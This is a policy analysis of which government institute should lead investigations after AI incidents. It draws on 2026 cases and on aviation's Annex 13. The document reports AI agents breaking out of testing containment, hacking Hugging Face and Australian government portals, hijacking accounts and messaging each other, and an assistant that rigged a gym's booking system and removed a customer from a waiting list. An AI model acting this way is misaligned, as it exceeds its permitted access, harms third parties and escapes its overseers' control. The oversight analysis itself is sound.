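Testing won't catch every danger, and a model can do harm before any institute has seen it. After an incident, governments have to decide again who does what, without a release date to plan around. The harm may occur in a country that had no part in testing the model, and some of the response needs legal powers that AI safety institutes don't have.

### The work after an incident

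Six duties follow an incident, in roughly this order:

| Duty | What an institute can do | What needs another body |
|---|---|---|
| Receive notice | Keep a contact who answers day and night | A law that makes developers report |
| Warn others | Tell other institutes and governments | Public alerts, usually from a cybersecurity agency |
| Preserve evidence | Ask the developer to keep its logs and a copy of the model | An order from a regulator or court, or a police search |
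| Investigate | Look for the technical cause, if the developer cooperates | Findings of crime, liability or rule-breaking |
| Get a fix | Recommend one | An order from a regulator or court |
| Check the fix | Rerun its tests | Forced access, if the developer refuses |

Warning others and preserving evidence can't wait for the investigation. A developer may delete old logs or replace the model within weeks, so someone has to ask it to keep the logs and the original model before anyone knows what went wrong. Checking the fix is the duty best suited to institutes because it is close to their normal work. It is also easy to forget once news coverage stops.

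A lead institute would be accountable for making sure all six duties are done, even though police, regulators and courts would do some of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. It is based in New York and has a large office in Paris. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to a July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

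The agents got into Hugging Face on 9 July. The company disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). Nine days later, it emerged that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

METR, a non-profit evaluator, responded to the news by calling for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. It published one in August, for which two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints their statement that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important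 to their conclusions.

However, OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 7–13 July, when about 1,200 agents were active, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI executives had said in early August that agents were already leaving each other messages in May. Outside researchers later found that agents had also hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses in May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

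The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had attacked three outside organisations during tests. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by late August the Commission had sent more than 30 AI companies questions about safety, security and training. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

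The Commission asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. In December it was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In the US, Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

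These inquiries overlap because they all need OpenAI's account of how its agents got out and what should have stopped them. Some repetition is useful, since a court, a regulator and a technical researcher need different things from that account. But no outside body seems to have been responsible for finding and warning anyone else the agents had harmed. OpenAI did that itself, and it went badly in Australia.

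### The breach in Australia

OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website almost three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which was a separate incident. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents also breached two state bodies, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health.

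The table follows the Medicare case, using the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
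| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, sees the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI apologised, explaining that it had waited because it wanted to give a full account and accepting that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But Australia was responsible for the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the AI Safety Institute hearing the news. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that OpenAI's notice was late and poorly delivered. It also found that Australia had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, and that officials were slow to see the wider implications of an accidental one.

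OpenAI also decided which incidents to disclose. It judged that a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, fell below its threshold because the agent's access "seemed consistent with public access". This judgment may well be right, but the institute had no say in it.

Australia accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). A parliamentary committee went further and proposed placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents. OpenAI told the committee it would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for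 independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

### What developers already have to report

| Rule | Who gets the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
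| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, but 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| US task force's statement of 9 October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The EU code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. It requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved. The American task force's demand for reports of security incidents doesn't create a legal duty by itself, and Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI.

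The European and Californian deadlines start when the developer finds out about the incident, so a developer that rarely reviews its logs will have less to report. If the code's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had until 17 August to report it, and California's limit would have given it until 27 August. OpenAI took 29 days. Neither limit would have affected the 54 days before OpenAI found out, when it apparently hadn't noticed the breach.

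The break-ins may also fall outside these laws. SB 53 mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, which could be relevant here, but an agent that reads files on a government server wouldn't normally count.

The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and some lawyers think this puts both summer incidents outside the AI Office's authority. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean planned trials rather than accidental escapes. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the law does apply, the AI Office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, a lawyer told The Next Web.

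The larger gap is that OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table without telling Australia anything. Developers report to California under its law and to European authorities under the EU's, but neither law requires them to warn a third country where their model has done damage.

### Three simple rules for choosing the lead

The lead could go to the institute that tested the model, the state where the harm occurred or the developer's home state. Each works well for some incidents and badly for others.

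| Incident | Tester leads | State of the harm leads | Home state leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in one country | Knows the model but not the victim | Best choice | May take little interest |
| Harm in twenty countries | Best choice | Produces twenty leads | Can reach the developer, but may protect it |
| Escape during internal testing | May never have seen the model | May not know it has a case | Best choice |
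| Open-weight model with no operator | Best choice, if there is one | Can act against local users | Can't recall the model |

#### Harm in one country

In August 2026 an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the case to warn people about agents that take shortcuts. An Australian institute should lead on a case like this, rather than a British or American one, because the gym, the customers and the relevant law are all in Australia. It could ask whoever had tested the model whether they had seen the behaviour before.

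#### Harm in twenty countries

If the same fault damages hospital records in twenty countries, a rule that the country where the harm occurred should lead doesn't single out one country. The countries could choose the one with the most damage, but they would have to measure the damage first, and the country with the most could change every week. A country that didn't want to lead could also be tempted not to look closely for harm, as the EU's Dublin asylum rules tempted border states not to fingerprint new arrivals.

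The institute that tested the model is a better choice to lead after an incident because it already has the file. A Dublin take-back request sends an asylum case to the country that already has the file for the same reason. The institute could also rerun its old tests to see whether the fault was there before release.

The Dublin comparison does not hold in one respect, because an institute that reported the model safe would be investigating its own mistake and might prefer to blame the way a hospital had set the model up. The second team should handle that part of the investigation.

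#### An escape during internal testing

A model that escapes from its developer's own tests may be one no institute has seen, like the prototype in the Hugging Face case. The victims may not know what happened to them, and Australia didn't for almost three months. The home state can at least reach the company's staff and records, and its courts can order the company to hand things over. But the state may also protect the company, or keep the details secret for national security reasons.

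#### An open-weight model with no operator

Suppose people in many countries are running copies of an open-weight model that turns out to help with attacks on water systems. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies, so its home state can do little more than ask it to stop distributing the old one.

Fixing the problem would mostly mean protecting the targets. Download sites could remove the model, and each country could warn its water companies and prosecute attackers on its own territory. Only the technical investigation needs a lead institute. The institute that tested the model has a head start, but any competent institute could run the investigation.

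### How aviation investigators share a case

In air accident investigations, one country leads and several others have a right to take part. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where the accident occurred responsible for the investigation. That country must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the country where its operator is based. Each of them may appoint a representative, who can visit the scene, examine the evidence, question witnesses and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with more limited rights.

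The state of occurrence can also hand the investigation to another state, as Ukraine did with the Netherlands after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. If the state of occurrence neither investigates nor hands over the case, another state involved can ask to take it. If it gets no answer within 30 days, it should investigate with whatever information it has. This rule handles a failure to reply better than Dublin III does, because the work goes to a state that has asked for it.

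After an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, French experts read the flight recorders, and American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. The American safety board thought the final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, and published its own comments.

Aviation regulators in each country, not the investigators, decided whether other 737 MAX aircraft could fly. China grounded the aircraft the day after the crash and the EU's regulator the day after that. The US followed on the third day, saying it had been waiting for evidence. That may have been a sound reason, but the manufacturer's home state was still among the last to act. This is one more argument for separating the investigation from the power to order a fix.

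Three things help Annex 13 to work:

- **Wreckage.** Much of the evidence is in one place, and the state that leads has physical control of it.
- **A treaty duty.** Nearly every country belongs to the convention, so the states involved know their roles before an accident.
- **No-blame reports.** The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. American law even keeps the national board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and crews to speak openly.

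An investigation still depends on the lead's good faith. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, led the investigation into its own missile strike, and did not send the flight recorders to France to be read until July.

AI lacks all three. After the Medicare breach, the server showed what the agent had done in Australia, but OpenAI held the records of why. No treaty gives Australia a right to see them. Most of the official inquiries into OpenAI could also end in fines or damages, so its lawyers have good reason to limit what it says. Mengesha adds that AI harms often don't fit clear categories. An aircraft crash is obvious, but OpenAI had to decide whether its agent's visit to a government website was an incident.

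AI investigators have some advantages over air crash investigators. Several countries can study the same logs at once, because logs are easy to copy. Investigators can also rerun the model many times in a safe setting to see how often it misbehaves, which isn't possible with a crashed aircraft.

### A contact that someone answers

OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours and took another week to reach the AI Safety Institute. A list of the right contacts would have taken little effort to make and would have prevented much of that delay.

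Other fields have had such arrangements for years. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which set time limits for reporting outbreaks, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard way of classifying nuclear incidents. The health regulations also require each country to keep a contact point that the World Health Organization can reach at any time.

Few countries have an equivalent for AI. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries with experts from China and abroad. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in exchanging information across borders and in joint exercises. It used only public information from before September 2026, so it would have missed any confidential channels.

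Each of the network's ten members could name one contact point that is always staffed, and the network could give the list to every large developer. Twice a year, the coordinator could send a practice alert and record how long each member took to answer. For countries outside the network, alerts could go to the national computer emergency response team, which many countries already have. With a short, shared severity scale, officials who don't know what an AI agent is could tell whether to alert a minister immediately.

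### A draft rule

None of the three simple rules works for every incident, but a combination could:

1. Any institute that hears of an incident tells the coordinator and every country it knows to be affected within 24 hours. This doesn't commit it to any further work.
2. While nobody knows which model was responsible, the first affected country with an institute holds the case.
3. If a released model has done harm in only one country, that country's institute leads.
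4. If there is harm in several countries, or the model escaped during internal testing, the institute that leads on the developer's current models takes the case. If there isn't one, the developer's home institute gets the first offer and has 24 hours to accept in writing.
5. If nobody has accepted by then, the lead goes to the first affected country whose institute is willing. If none is willing, the coordinator picks the next qualified institute on the rota.

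On the first day, the lead asks the developer to preserve its evidence. The lead also decides which period the investigation covers. Every affected country and the home state can appoint a representative, who sees the evidence, comments on the draft and can attach a dissent. This right should extend to countries outside the network. Representatives may have to accept secrecy rules for some material, but the lead can't use secrecy to avoid telling a country that its own systems are affected.

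The lead's report covers causes and fixes, and leaves blame to regulators, police and courts, which run their own cases. The lead gives each of them the same factual timeline so that they don't all have to build one. The lead can't promise that a court will never use what the developer says, because that would take a new law. Until governments pass such a law, a developer facing a lawsuit may tell the lead very little, even though the first few weeks are usually the best time to collect evidence.

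The lead could copy the EU code's four-week interval for updates, so that developers could write one set of reports for everybody. Once the developer says it has fixed the problem, the second team should check the fix within a month, and the case stays open until that check is done.

### The July case under the draft rule

Suppose that the rule had been in force in July 2026, and that CAISI led on OpenAI's models after accepting the duties in writing.

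On 9 July, no institute knows about the break-in, so none acts. Hugging Face discloses it on 16 July, and within a day the institutes have told each other. Nobody has publicly named OpenAI by then, so the institutes can't choose the lead by model or developer. Under the second step, the US leads for the time being because Hugging Face has its headquarters there. France could object that some of the affected staff or systems were in Paris, but it would have a representative anyway, and the argument isn't worth a delay.

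When OpenAI admits responsibility on 21 July, CAISI keeps the case under the fourth step. It asks OpenAI to preserve its logs from the spring onwards and decides what period to investigate. The activity in May would then be part of the case as soon as OpenAI mentioned it, instead of falling mostly outside the dates the company had chosen. CAISI could still invite METR and Redwood Research to do the technical work, since they were able to start quickly and knew what to look for.

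CAISI also asks OpenAI to search its past runs for other victims and report each one when it finds it. OpenAI's team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If it tells CAISI that day, Australia hears by 13 August, four weeks before the real email and more than five weeks before its AI Safety Institute found out. The rule couldn't have prevented most of the 54-day delay before that, though a deadline for the search might have shortened it a little by making OpenAI look sooner.

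Australia then joins the case with its own representative. The two break-ins were separate, but both came from agents that OpenAI was running internally with too little containment, so one investigation makes more sense than two. Australia keeps control of its own servers and review, and can see the records that explain the agent's behaviour.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and increased its monitoring. Under the draft, the second team would test whether those controls work. In October, the AI Office asked about similar issues, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, but reading a company's answers is a weaker check than testing its controls.

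The Commission and California would go ahead with their cases as before. They could start from CAISI's timeline, and the Commission might have learned from it by September whether the agents had hit anyone in the EU.

All of this depends on the American government, which could tell CAISI to accept the lead and share nothing. The AI Office could then demand the records itself, but it might lose the argument about the research exemption. Australia would have only its own server logs and whatever OpenAI chose to send.
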